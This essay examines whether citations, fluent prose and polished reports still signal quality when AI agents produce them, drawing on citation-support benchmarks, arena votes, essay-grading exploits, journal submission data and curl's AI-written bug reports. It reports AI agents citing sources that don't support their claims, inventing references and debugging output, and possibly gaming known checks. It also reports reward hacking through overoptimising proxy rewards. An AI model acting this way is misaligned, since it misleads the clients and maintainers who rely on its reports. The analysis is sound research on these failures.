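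An agent with a search tool can cite many working, relevant pages without checking that they support its claims. The tool returns web addresses, usually with a title and a few lines of text. The addresses nearly always work because the search engine has visited them, and the pages are usually on topic because the engine matched them to a query the agent wrote about the claim. Citing 20 of them takes 20 short insertions. But to learn how much a filter reduced illness in a trial, and in which children, the agent has to open the article and find the passage. It then has to match that result to the right sentence while handling material from dozens of other pages.

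Producing a citation that exists and is on topic takes an agent the same effort whether it has read the pages or only seen the search results. Citations therefore no longer meet Spence's condition that a signal must be harder to produce for those who lack the quality it signals.

### References to papers that don't exist

References that a model writes from memory, without searching, may fail even the existence check, because the model can produce a plausible author, title and journal for a paper that doesn't exist. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) quotes results from CiteAudit, a 2026 benchmark, in which the rate of invented citations ranged from 11% to 57% across commercial models.

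Some fabricated references end up in journals. *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (Practical Neurology, 2026) summarises an audit published in The Lancet, which found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of the more than 2.4 million biomedical papers it covered. That is only about one paper in 850, but the rate rose sharply between 2023 and early 2026. The timing suggests that language models contributed, though we can't tell from the count how any particular reference came about.

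According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the auditors believe that peer reviewers don't routinely verify references, and want publishers to do it automatically before review. Reviewers probably had little reason to before, since professional authors rarely invented sources. (Ingelfinger did mention that cited sources were "occasionally even imaginary", so it was never unknown.)

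A program can check that a cited source exists by looking up its title in a database, but checking that the source supports the report's claim is much harder. Clients should still require that every source exists, since inventing one is a serious fault. However, an agent can meet that requirement by running a search, and a report that passes may still misstate every source it cites.

### Good links and unsupported claims

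Onweller and colleagues, who work at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, measured how far apart the checks can drift. They drew 130 research questions from two existing benchmarks, and had agents built on 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program split each report into sentences and matched them with their citations, and another fetched every cited page. Each pair of sentence and source then went through three yes-or-no checks:

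- whether the link opened a readable page
- whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence, as decided by a judge model
- whether the page supported the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence, also decided by a judge model. A claim failed if the page contradicted it or didn't contain it, or if the judge was uncertain.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
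|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
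| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The open models Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B each produced a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions, so their rows are based on few reports. For each of the other eleven models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of linked pages were relevant. Their support rates ranged from 39% to 77%.

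GPT-5.4 is the clearest example of the problem. All its links worked (to within rounding) and the pages it cited were the second most relevant in the test, but fewer than half of them supported the claim. Relevance has some use for comparing models. Across the eleven leading models, its correlation with support is about 0.58, or about 0.41 without Claude Opus 4.5, though neither figure is reliable with so few models. But relevance is a poor guide to how many of a report's citations support its claims, which is what a client with one report needs to know.

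A long list of citations may be a bad sign in agents' reports, whereas in human articles it is mostly unrelated to accuracy. OpenAI's models cited most and had support rates of 39% to 59%, while Anthropic's models had 52% to 77%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model which draws on more passages is more likely to mix them up. But this comparison is between three companies whose models differ in many other ways.

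### How much to trust these figures

The study's support rates are less certain than its link rates. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge model's decisions by hand while adjusting it, and don't report how often they agreed with it. The relevance check used only the first 5,000 characters of each document, perhaps two printed pages. If the support check used the same shortened text, it would have failed any claim whose evidence came later.

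The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. That suits some writing, but if an agent added a linking remark of its own, the program would mark it as unsupported by a source the agent never meant to cite for it. People checking human work also have trouble telling which claims a reference covers, so Baethge and Jergas advise putting each reference next to its claim. The support rates could also be too high, because the judge was told to pass claims that were merely consistent with the source.

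The study may also have asked each model only 30 questions, not 130, since every success rate it reports is a multiple of one-thirtieth (83.3%, 93.3%, 96.7% and so on). The exact rates are probably also out of date, because the companies have since released newer models.

These faults affect the individual support rates more than the difference between models. The same program and judge evaluated Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini. Their links worked equally well, but their support rates were 38 points apart, so checking whether the links worked would not have revealed that gap.

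The study of the eleven leading models had no human comparison. Their average failure rate of 45% is far above the 16.9% for medical authors, and near the top of the range Baethge and Jergas would expect for a new study. Claude Opus 4.5's 23% is well inside that range. Taken at face value, these rates mean that nine of a report's 20 citations would fail if an average model in this group wrote it, and about five if Claude Opus 4.5 did. However, most of the medical articles had been through peer review, and people checked them against different definitions of an error. A fair test would give human authors the same questions and web search, then check their first drafts in the same way. Many of them might do worse than medical authors do in print.

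### Longer searches

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the agents could search by capping their tool calls, which are uses of a tool such as web search.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: page is relevant | GPT-5.4: page supports the claim | Claude Opus 4.6: page is relevant | Claude Opus 4.6: page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
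| 30 | 97.8% | 43.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 35.5% | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

As the number of tool calls rose from two to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of links that worked and of sources that were relevant both stayed above 92%. A client who judged the reports by their links would have seen no difference between an agent that made two calls and one that made 150, and might well have preferred the second because its report looked more thorough.

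More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls, so the size of the fall depends heavily on the two-call figure, which may be based on very few citations. The study doesn't report sample sizes for this test. The two-call figures of 78.6% and 80.0% could come from as few as 14 and 5 citations. At 50 calls, Claude Opus 4.6's percentages are consistent with a sample of 49. Both columns fall consistently, so a real decline is likely, but its size is uncertain, and two models are too few to show how general it is.

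Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which the agent still finds good pages but loses track of which information came from which page. That is plausible, but they didn't test it against other explanations. An agent that searches longer may find longer documents, and a shortened version of a long document is more likely to leave out the evidence. The agent may also write more sentences that combine several sources, which no single page will fully support. Nobody trained the agent or selected reports for their citations as part of the test, so whether Goodhart's law contributes to the decline is a separate question.

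The number of supported claims can also rise while their share falls. GPT-5.4's percentages would fit 11 supported claims out of 14 at 2 calls and 45 out of 98 at 10 calls. In that case the longer search would have given the client about four times as many supported claims, but also 53 unsupported ones instead of 3, and the client would have to open the sources to tell them apart.

### What people reward

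If readers could sense when a source doesn't support a claim, they would mark an agent down for weak citations. Evidence on this comes from two websites where users ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks from members of the public, who compared models that could search the web. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected about 20,000 votes from 102 researchers on questions about scientific literature. Each researcher had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training for the task.

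Both teams analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every language model a strength and can include other features of the answers:

chance that answer A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γd))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, d is the normalised difference between their answers in some feature, and γ is how much that feature sways voters. If the models are equally strong and their answers differ by one normalised unit in number of citations, a γ of 0.209 gives the model with more citations a 55% chance of winning.

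| Feature of the answer | γ among Search Arena's public | γ among SciArena's researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Citations that contradict the claim | no significant effect | counted with irrelevant ones |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

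Public voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Among the irrelevant citations, Miroyan and colleagues found models citing loosely related pages, inventing connections, or stating conclusions that went slightly beyond the source. These faults are hard to spot without opening the cited page. The researchers' votes penalized bad citations as much as they rewarded good ones.

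The Search Arena figures for support and relevance are correlations from only about 800 conversations, labelled by a language model. Longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, and voters liked longer answers, so length may explain part of both coefficients. But length wouldn't easily explain why the two are so similar.

### Why the two groups differ

The obvious explanation is the voters' expertise. A researcher who asks about a familiar field may already know the cited papers and notice when an answer gets one wrong. SciArena voters also seem to judge more carefully than Search Arena users. On SciArena, a second expert in a closely related field agreed with the first in 82% of cases. On Search Arena, three experts reviewed 100 votes and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

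The websites also differ. SciArena gave both models the same 30 passages from papers, so its answers differed more in how they used sources than in which sources they had found. It also removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points, so voters had less besides the content to judge by. Because Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, voters' strong dislike of contradicting citations could hide that they don't mind irrelevant ones.

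The votes also don't prove that the researchers checked the sources. An answer that misuses its papers probably contains more false statements, and an expert can spot those without following the links. If that is what happened, the researchers' advantage would shrink on questions outside their field, and people most often commission reports on questions outside their own field.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. They separated the number of citations from their variety, which they measured by entropy:

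variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Eight citations of eight different studies score 3. Eight citations that go seven times to one study and once to another score about 0.54.

They controlled for the answers' length, the amount of unique content in each, and differences between models and types of question. A one-standard-deviation advantage in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same advantage in number lowered it by 3.5 points. In a second dataset, with 169 comparisons by doctoral-level annotators, the effects had the same directions but were larger (up 11.7 points and down 6.5).

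This seems to contradict the small positive effect of citation count that Zhao and colleagues found in the same votes. The results probably differ because the two analyses held different things constant. Answers with more citations usually cite more sources, too, and readers like that. When the variety of sources is held constant, extra citations mostly repeat sources that the answer has already used, which readers may find tiresome. This suggests that a client would do slightly better to count distinct sources than citations. Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether the sources supported the claims, so their result doesn't show whether readers notice unsupported ones.

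They did find that annotators in the second dataset penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list, a fault readers can see on the page. The penalty was 10.1 points per standard deviation.

### Judge models and the look of a reference

Clients who can't read every source may use a judge model instead. Zhao and colleagues tested several judge models on 2,000 of the SciArena comparisons. The best, OpenAI's o3, picked the researchers' choice 65.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

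Hou and colleagues tested how four open judge models respond to errors in an answer's reference list. They damaged the list but left the answer's text unchanged, then measured how much less often each judge preferred the answer. Wrong publication years and titles with shuffled words lowered the preference by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the judge and the type of damage. Random wrong years from the past lowered it more than future years did, even though a future publication year is impossible.

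In another version, they swapped the web addresses so that the titles linked to the wrong papers. This lowered the judges' preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for just two of the four judges. The judges could not open the links, whereas the human annotators in both datasets had access to the sources. A judge that fetches each page, as in the PwC study, can at least try to compare each claim with its source.

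## Does polished writing still show expertise?

Someone who can't check a report's sources can still notice how well it reads. Fluent prose with the right technical vocabulary usually takes practice in the subject, so editors and employers have long treated it as a sign of a capable author. Testing companies built this assumption into a scoring formula decades before language models could write.

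### Programs that grade essays

In the 1960s Ellis Page, who developed the first essay-grading program, distinguished the quality a grader cares about from a measurable stand-in for it. For example, a computer that could not judge whether a student had chosen words aptly could still count the words that were not on a list of common ones. Students with better diction would probably use more of these uncommon words.

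*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes E-rater, a later program that worked the same way. It belongs to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for applicants to graduate school. E-rater scored vocabulary by the rarity and length of the words, and development by the number of paragraphs and their average length. It also counted the total length of the essay. ETS weighted the features so that their sum came as close as possible to the grades people had given a large collection of student essays. Perelman compares such features to a large home library, which suggests that the owner reads a lot, though an interior decorator could have ordered the books by the foot.

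Perelman and three students built the BABEL generator over four weekly meetings in 2014 to find out whether e-rater responded to anything else. It turns one to three keywords into pages of nonsense full of long, rare words. One of its essays, which received the highest possible grade, contains the sentence "Society will always authenticate curriculum; some for assassinations and others to a concession."

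The team bought online practice GRE tests, in which e-rater graded essays from 1 to 6. The 38 nonsense essays averaged 5.3. Perelman's web page *BABEL Generator* lists each essay's length and grade, sorted below.

| Length in words | Essays | Graded 4 | Graded 5 | Graded 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–558 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 621–946 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

The team made the long essays by generating two from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together, so the second essay added nothing a reader could use. An essay of 1,071 words got no grade because it exceeded the limit.

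A milder version of the trick had much less effect. In an ETS study from the same year, researchers replaced 5% of the words in student essays with longer, rarer ones, and the grades rose only modestly. Those essays were still similar to the ones ETS had used to set the weights. BABEL's essays were very different because they used rare words without making sense, whereas a student who knows a thousand rare words has normally learned to use them sensibly.

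BABEL's essays would probably have failed in the real exam, where a person also graded each essay and a second person replaced e-rater if the two grades disagreed. But students could exploit the same weakness without a generator. On one GRE task, e-rater's grades for test-takers from mainland China averaged more than half a point higher than human graders' grades. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might have taught students to memorise long, grammatical passages that human graders recognised as off topic.

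ETS later updated e-rater to detect BABEL's output. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, report that it could flag these essays without adversely affecting a large set of genuine ones, and warn that BABEL is only one way to game the system. Perelman replies that the flag left the grading mostly unchanged. In one of the 2018 paper's tests, the updated e-rater still gave a 5 to about three-quarters of 20,000 essays.

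### Complex prose in research papers

BABEL's nonsensical essays can mislead scoring programs, but no human reader would mistake them for good work. Language models write prose that makes sense, so their polish can mislead people too. Most of the evidence for this comes from people who use AI tools and choose for themselves what to submit. It shows what happens when a sign of expertise becomes easy to produce, but an agent trained to produce that sign might behave differently.

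The largest study, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), covers 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. Preprints are papers posted online before or without peer review. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, which includes mathematics, physics and computer science among other fields. Another 676,000 came from SSRN, mainly for the social sciences and law, and 221,000 from bioRxiv, for biology.

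To identify AI assistance, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts written before 2023. The originals and the rewrites gave them word frequencies typical of people and of the model. They flagged later abstracts whose words looked more like the model's.

They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch Reading Ease score, a standard formula from the time before computers could judge text:

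reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Under the Flesch Reading Ease formula, an abstract averaging 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43, while one averaging 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about 12. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the sign so that harder text got a higher complexity score. Like e-rater's features, the formula does not measure meaning.

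The study measured quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers without signs of AI assistance, more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in all three collections, but among AI-assisted papers it was associated with a lower chance. AI-assisted papers were also more complex on average, so complex writing became more common as it stopped being a good sign of quality.

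The reversal also appeared when complexity was measured by syllables per word alone, or by how often authors used present-participle clauses. Promotional language followed the same pattern. The result held after controlling for the paper's field and the month it was posted.

Kusumegi and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public, using reviewers' scores instead of eventual publication. Complexity was again associated with higher scores for human-written papers and lower scores for AI-assisted ones. This replication matters because publication by a fixed date is a crude test. A preprint posted in May 2024 had only a few weeks to get published, however good it was.

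The other limits are harder to address. Kusumegi and colleagues ran their detector only on abstracts, and it almost certainly missed authors who edited the model's text heavily. If those authors also wrote better papers, the AI-assisted group would look worse than it was. The researchers say they can't establish cause and effect because authors chose whether to use AI. Their data end before reasoning models and research agents arrived, and they accept that newer tools could amplify or even reverse the pattern.

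Some things did improve. After they started using AI, authors posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar authors who didn't use it, depending on the collection. The increase was largest for researchers likely to be writing in a second language. Authors who used AI also cited newer and less famous work, and they cited significantly more books in two of the three collections.

### One journal's submissions

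*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the management journal *Organization Science* of its own submissions, covers all 6,957 papers submitted between January 2021 and February 2026. Pangram, a commercial detector, gave each abstract an AI score from 0 to 100%. In a sample of about 230 full manuscripts, a high score for the abstract usually meant heavy AI use throughout, though individual papers varied a lot.

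Submissions were 42% higher in the two years after the end of 2023 than in the two years before. Average reading ease was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. Heavily AI-written papers account for nearly all of both changes.

Gartenberg and colleagues describe this fall in reading ease as a fall in writing quality. Kusumegi and colleagues used the same formula and would describe the same fall as a rise in complexity, which they treat as a traditional sign of merit. Both groups therefore agree that AI makes the words in academic prose longer and the text harder to read, but they describe the change in opposite terms. Neither description fits very well, because by other measures in the *Organization Science* study, AI-written abstracts were better, with fewer passive verbs, less hedging and more specific statements, but they also contained more jargon and more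 abstract nouns made from verbs.

The studies disagree about human writing. Kusumegi and colleagues found that harder prose was associated with success when people wrote it. Among *Organization Science* submissions with little or no AI writing, those that survived screening were slightly easier to read than the group as a whole (0.10 against 0.04 standard deviations above average). Both relationships may be weak, and customs differ between fields. Management editors may be less patient with long sentences than physics reviewers are. It is risky to assume that a general rule about "good academic style" held even before AI.

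### How the editors decided

The journal's editors read papers for their content, so their decisions measure quality better than any formula. An editor can reject a paper at once or send it to expert reviewers. The best realistic outcome after review is an invitation to revise and resubmit. The table covers submissions since the release of ChatGPT.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Average reading ease (standard deviations) | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
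|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 0.04 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | −0.33 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | −0.61 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | −1.27 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with light AI use did at least as well as those with almost none, and the difference in invitations between the two groups could be due to chance. Papers with more than 30% AI use did much worse.

The last column exaggerates the gap somewhat. Of the 144 heavily AI-written papers that went to reviewers, 46 had neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, presumably because they were recent and still under review, compared with only 97 of the 1,550 papers with little or no AI writing. Among papers with a decision, reviewers and editors invited revisions for 15% of the heavily AI-written ones and 23% of the others. If the undecided papers do as well as the decided ones, the 3.2% will rise to a little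 under 5%, still far below the other group. The figures for rejection without review aren't affected, since editors make those decisions early.

The table may also explain the reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found. They sorted papers into just two groups, with and without AI assistance. Among the *Organization Science* papers, readability fell as the AI score rose (a correlation of −0.4), and papers scoring above 30% also did worse with editors. The most complex papers in the AI-assisted group may therefore simply be those written mostly by a model. Complexity would then correlate with rejection even if no reviewer objected to it. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

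Hard-to-read prose explains little of the editors' verdicts. With reading ease held constant, papers with fully AI-written abstracts were still about 27 percentage points more likely to be rejected immediately than papers with fully human-written ones. The gap fell to 19 points when Gartenberg and colleagues also controlled for whether a team was based entirely at institutions in countries where English is not the main language. They conclude that the editors noticed deeper faults in the papers, and think it unlikely that editors recognised AI text and marked it down. But it is hard to rule out that editors did so, because a paper can have a recognisable AI style that reading-ease formulas don't measure.

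When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the effect of AI writing was no longer statistically significant, so the main difference may be in who uses AI heavily. They suggest that authors with weak papers may turn to AI as a last resort, and that others may accept its text without thinking hard about it. Of these two explanations, only uncritical acceptance would make a given author's papers worse.

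Career incentives also seem to matter. Some business schools had shifted their publishing towards a list of ranked journals after the list appeared in 2005. After ChatGPT came out, AI-written submissions from these schools rose more than those from otherwise similar schools. Researchers at these schools had more to gain from an extra submission, and AI had made it easy to write.

The editors could still tell good papers from bad, but the journal needed more editors to handle the larger number of papers. It went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60.

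### Cover letters when everyone can tailor them

Freelancer.com is a useful comparison because employers there hire quickly and then find out how the job went. Galdin and Silbert's score for how well a proposal suits the job stopped predicting five-star work once AI writing had spread. Before ChatGPT, employers were 30% to 40% more likely to choose a proposal that scored three points higher on the 18-point scale. That advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after Freelancer.com introduced its own writing tool.

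In money, the value employers placed on a proposal one standard deviation better fell from about $26 to $15. So employers adjusted, but apparently not all the way, because they were still paying something for a sign that no longer predicted good work in the data. (Only hired workers have a result to measure, which could hide some remaining link.)

Both before and after ChatGPT, doubling the time a worker spent on a proposal was associated with a rise of a little over 3 percentage points in the chance of a five-star rating. Time spent was therefore still a sign of a better worker, but employers can't see it, and after ChatGPT they could no longer infer it from the text.

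Cui and colleagues followed 5.8 million applications on the same platform from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring more simply, by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. After the tool's launch, the correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 52%. It fell both for letters written with the tool and for those written without it. Employers couldn't tell which letters were written with the tool, so workers who still did their own tailoring got less credit for it.

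Experienced employers reacted more strongly than newcomers. Employers in general relied more on workers' platform records, and the correlation between reputation and being contacted rose by 22%. A record of completed jobs is harder to fake than a letter, but someone applying for a first job has no such record.

How much this harmed the market is less clear. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, but these figures come from a simulation of the extreme case in which written proposals carry no information. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, completed jobs or wages in the five months after the launch. Employers could still be hiring somewhat different people without the totals changing, and five months may be too short for effects to appear.

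In Galdin and Silbert's data, proposals written with the tool scored lower when workers spent more time on them, but Cui and colleagues found that workers were more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing the tool's draft. An extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point increase in the offer rate, about two-thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted letters. The comparison is loose because the samples cover different jobs and periods, but it suggests that workers' edits lowered the letters' scores while making them more appealing to employers.

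### Security reports for curl

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. For years the project paid outsiders who found security flaws in it. Writing a plausible report used to require a good understanding of the code, so the maintainers could expect a well-written report to be worth investigating.

During 2025 the project received a flood of well-written reports about vulnerabilities that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, examines one in the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The function that the report called faulty did not exist, the crash it described did not happen, and its debugging tool output was made up. Such reports were typically confident and excessively polite. The maintainers still had to investigate them, and assessing a single report can take hours or days.

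According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, Stenberg first used a form that asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. On 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying for reports because it was receiving too many worthless ones.

The reports then improved much more than the maintainers had expected. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that worthless reports were no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI and they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The maintainers confirmed 15% to 16% of them as real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024, before the flood of AI reports. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs. The 2024 share provides something like a human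 baseline, which few other cases have.

Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October the project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent. Stenberg calls them typically accurate, but far too long and repetitive.

The share of reports that were right was low in 2025 and much higher a year later, but the prose was fluent throughout, so style was a poor guide to whether a report was right. Ending the payments removed the reward for sending in guesses, but AI tools also got better at the same time, and the project briefly moved its reporting to another website. Stenberg's account isn't enough to tell how much each change contributed to the improvement.

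Reporters now often include a small program that triggers the flaw. Stenberg says this used to be a difficult part of the work and now takes "just a prompt or two". Producing the program now takes as little effort as producing the prose, but the program is still useful because a maintainer can run it and see whether anything breaks. The debugging output in the 2025 report was only text, and it was as easy to invent as the rest of the report.

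Fluent explanations can also hide that the sender doesn't understand the work. The number of proposed changes to curl's code rose steeply in autumn 2026. Many were made with AI and came with long generated explanations. In the weekly update *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026, Stenberg suspects that some contributors send these explanations because they don't understand what their agent produced. The project now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time.

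The closest the curl project has come to judging an AI system working on its own is a scan by Anthropic, which Stenberg (2026) describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. In November, Anthropic's automated service reported 45 security vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

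The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 reports identified a real fault. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of them, compared with about 43% of the reports the project had received earlier in the year. Part of the difference is because the project had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

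Stenberg points out that human reporters also misjudge that line. Drawing it requires knowing how people use curl, and many of the faults in the scan were ones no user had run into. Skilled people can supply some of that knowledge. Engineers at the security company Aisle spent about a year examining curl with AI tools, and Stenberg's post *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) credits them with 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in the program.

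## Is optimisation the cause, or something else?

A criterion can stop tracking quality without anyone optimising for it. The mistaken reports that curl received in 2025 were as fluent as the accurate ones it received a year later, and nobody seems to have trained an agent to impress curl's maintainers. Goodhart's law is one possible explanation when a criterion fails to track quality, but other explanations lead to different predictions.

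### Six explanations

Suppose half of the agent-written filter reports that pass the foundation's checks reach the wrong conclusion. Extremal Goodhart explains this if selection or training has pushed the agent towards kinds of report that were rare when people came to trust the checks, such as the ones with 60 skimmed sources. Selection on noise has a milder effect. The foundation picks the highest-scoring report, and because part of that score is luck, the report is worse than its score suggests but still better than one picked at random.

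Two explanations don't require any selection or training. The signs of quality may have become easy for everyone to produce, so good and bad reports now both have them, as would happen in Spence's model if a tool made education easier for everyone to get. Or the agent may be weaker at whatever the foundation doesn't check. An agent that writes well and finds real sources but reasons poorly about trials would produce bad reports with these signs on its first attempt.

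The check may also have been faulty for human work. If human reports that pass are wrong as often as agent reports that pass, the problem is not specific to agents. An agent that knows the check may also deliberately game it, for example by adding figures that the fact-checking script will easily find.

In the table, the starting point is the quality of the agent's work before anyone selects or trains it for the criterion.

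| Explanation | Can quality fall below its starting point? | Does the gap grow with optimisation pressure? | Does the gap shrink as models improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Goodhart | Yes | Yes, and quality eventually falls | Not reliably, and it may grow |
| Selection on noise | No, if the noise is independent of quality | Yes, but quality usually keeps rising or levels off | Somewhat, because less poor work can pass by luck |
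| Signs cheap for everyone | No, but accepted work gets worse because the check no longer sorts it | No, it appears when the tool does | The sign stays uninformative, but the work improves |
| Agent weaker at what is unchecked | No | No, it is there at the first attempt | Yes |
| Check faulty for human work too | No, unless something exploits the fault | No, with the same exception | Only because there is less poor work |
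| Deliberate gaming | Yes | Yes, with more chances to find a trick | Depends on the model's inclination as well as its ability |

More than one explanation can apply. For instance, an optimiser can exploit a fault that was always in the check. Hiding the check helps identify deliberate gaming, since an agent can't aim at a check it doesn't know about.

A gap between score and quality that grows with optimisation pressure is weak evidence for extremal Goodhart, because selecting on a noisy score also produces one. In the earlier example with normal noise, the highest-scoring of 20 reports scored 1.7 points above its quality and the highest-scoring of 100 scored 2.3 points above, but the one chosen from 100 was still the better report.

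Yes-or-no checks can mislead in a similar way. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy coding tasks and 100 hard ones. Each attempt has a 50% chance of producing a correct patch on an easy task and a 1% chance on a hard one. On either kind of task, it also has a 2% chance of producing a wrong patch that passes. One attempt per task gives about 51 correct patches and 4 wrong ones that pass. If the agent retries until every task passes, it produces about 129 correct patches and 71 wrong ones. The share of passing patches that are correct drops from 93% to 65%, not because the agent did anything unusual, but because the later passes come from tasks it can rarely solve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such false passes limit what repeated attempts can achieve, and that the best number of attempts is often small.

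Quality that falls below its starting point is much better evidence, and finding it requires an experiment that varies the pressure.

### Where quality turns down

The standard experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every level of optimisation pressure, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. This model compared pairs of answers to produce 100,000 labels, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and used the gold reward to measure how quality changed.

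Quality first rose and then fell. They measured how far the language model had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and fitted a curve for each method:

best-of-n: quality gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: quality gain = d(α − β log d)

A larger α makes the initial gain steeper, and a larger β makes it erode faster. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

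These distances correspond to very different amounts of optimisation. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. If quality peaked at 100 drafts, under the formula it wouldn't fall back to its starting point until about 5 million. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would undo the whole gain. If the curves hold more widely, a client who picks from a few dozen drafts faces much less risk than a developer who trains on the criterion.

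Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. They also found that larger proxies had a smaller β, and that more training data improved quality and reduced the decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues expected extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the downturn. This is reasonable, because normal or bounded noise that is independent of quality can't produce a downturn, and optimisation had moved the answers away from those the proxy had learned to score. But they did not test this explanation separately, and the errors could depend on quality for other reasons. Their gold reward was also itself a model, so the experiment can't show how people would have rated the answers.

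### How often it happens

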